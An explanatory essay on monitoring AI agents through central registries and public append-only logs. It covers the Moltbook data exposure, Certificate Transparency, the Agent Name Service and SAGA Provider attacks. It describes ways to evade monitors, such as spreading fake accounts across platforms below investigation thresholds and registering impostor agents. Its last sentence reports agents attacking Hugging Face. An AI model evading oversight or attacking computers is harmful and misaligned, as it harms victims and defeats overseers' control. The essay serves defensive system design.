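Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and exchange private messages. Early in 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Gal Nagli of Wiz could have posed as any agent and edited any post, according to Fortune (2026). Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook, which fixed it within hours.

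The database also showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook could not tell whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person pretending to be one. It had collected enough private data to do serious harm in a leak, but had not used its central position to limit how many identities one person could have.

In a reputation system built on such a database, an intruder could secretly rewrite honest ratings. ERC-8004 prevents this, though anyone can still post a false rating there. On Moltbook, an intruder could have changed an agent's whole history, and outsiders would have had no earlier copy to compare it with.

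### How a public log exposes a central party

Web browsers rely on central parties called certificate authorities, which vouch for the public key of each website. A browser trusts dozens of them, and any one of them can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of these certificates to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google learned of the certificate about seven weeks after it was issued, when a user in Iran reported a browser warning.

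Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper of Google described in a 2013 standard, makes certificates public. An authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without such promises. A false certificate will therefore either fail in the browser or appear in a log, where the website's real owner can find it.

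Anyone can check that a log has not removed or changed an entry. Suppose it holds four certificates with hashes a, b, c and d. The log combines them in pairs and signs the result:

R₄ = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that it contains the third certificate, the log supplies d and H(a, b). Anyone with the certificate can compute c and check that c, d and H(a, b) combine to give R₄. In a log with a billion entries, such a proof needs only about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

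When two more certificates arrive, with hashes e and f, the new signed value is

R₆ = H(R₄, H(e, f)).

An observer who kept R₄ needs only H(e, f) to confirm that the longer log still contains the first four entries unchanged. The log's operator would have to break the hash function to alter one of those entries undetected.

A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the website's owner and another to a victim. Observers can catch this by comparing the signed values they have received. Two conflicting values signed with the log's key prove the misconduct to everyone.

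In 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. After further problems, the main browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs did not prevent the false certificate from being issued, and they would have been useless if nobody had checked them.

A similar log could expose some of a dishonest SAGA Provider's misconduct. Laws and colleagues sort their attacks into six categories:

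| What the Provider does | Would a public log expose it? |
|---|---|
| Blocks or corrupts a registration | Yes, if the user looks for the entry |
| Admits users without checking who they are | No, because the entry looks normal |
| Leaks passwords or email addresses | No |
| Ignores an order to change or deactivate an agent | Often, if the owner checks that the change appears |
| Lets a forbidden agent make contact | Only if the log records every decision |
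| Blocks a permitted agent | Only if the log records every decision |

Recording every decision would show the public who deals with whom. The Provider may fail to act even on a correct entry, so an owner should also test whether a deactivated agent still responds.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service applies the same idea to agents. Ken Huang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a directory that looks up an agent's address and certificate from its name, much as the domain name system does for websites. In the version that the domain company GoDaddy has developed, an operator first proves that it controls a web domain. The registry then issues a certificate for a name that includes the domain and a version number, and records the registration and any renewals or revocations in an append-only log.

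Suppose an impostor tricks the registry into certifying a second agent under the domain of an established seller of supplier reports. The log now contains a registration the seller never requested. If the seller watches the log, it can have the certificate revoked, perhaps within hours. A buyer that insists on a logged certificate is then exposed only until the seller notices.

The version number gives buyers some of the history that a configuration hash would provide. But the operator decides when to declare a new version, and buyers cannot tell from the log whether the operator has secretly replaced the model.

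The service does little to limit the number of identities. A domain costs around $10 a year, less than the $17 needed to deter cheating on $20 reports, and its owner can create any number of names under it.

Laws and colleagues point out that a security design that relies on an Agent Name Service reintroduces a trusted central party, but the log reduces how much that party must be trusted. The registry can still make mistakes or show favouritism, though it can't easily hide what it registered. Like Kroehl's Combined Evidence Protocol, the log lets outsiders check what a central party did with the data it recorded, but neither can show that the data were true.

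### Privacy, power and reach

The most immediate drawback of central monitoring is the loss of privacy. A buyer that orders ten reports on the same supplier in a week may be planning to acquire it, and anyone who can see the orders could trade on that information. A monitor can collect less, as SAGA's Provider does by seeing who asks to contact whom but not the messages they exchange. That limit would have kept Moltbook users' private messages from being exposed. However, the contacts alone can still reveal a planned acquisition, and a monitor that cannot read reports will not detect a hundred copies of the same invented lawsuit. Keeping reports for a few months and then deleting them would be a reasonable compromise for many markets.

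Concentrated power is harder to deal with. A marketplace that also sells its own agents has a reason to ban its competitors' agents, and a ban could put a small operator out of business overnight. Public logs can show that a ban happened, but not whether it was fair. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring all but the smallest online platforms to give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and to file those reasons in a public database. Platforms write the entries themselves, so a false reason can look as good as a true one. An appeal to somebody outside the company would protect sellers better, but it would slow decisions.

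Competition between monitors would also limit their power, because a seller banned unfairly by one could move to another, but so could a seller banned for fraud. Each monitor would also see less than a single central one. If each investigates any group of 20 linked accounts, an attacker with 50 fakes can place ten on each of five platforms without triggering an investigation. Monitors could share lists of banned operators, but an honest operator listed by mistake would then be banned everywhere. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could support several Providers, but nobody has yet designed the protocols for them to work together.

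Some agents will remain outside any monitor's reach, because their operators live abroad, run open models on their own machines or want to avoid attention. A monitor can't switch those agents off, but it can often keep them away from customers. Most operators want access to payment systems, cloud computing and well-known marketplaces, and the companies that run these can demand registration. Requiring registration should work fairly well against a seller that wants to collect $20 from strangers. It gives little protection against an agent whose operator wants to break into a computer, because an attack doesn't require the victim to do business with the agent, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
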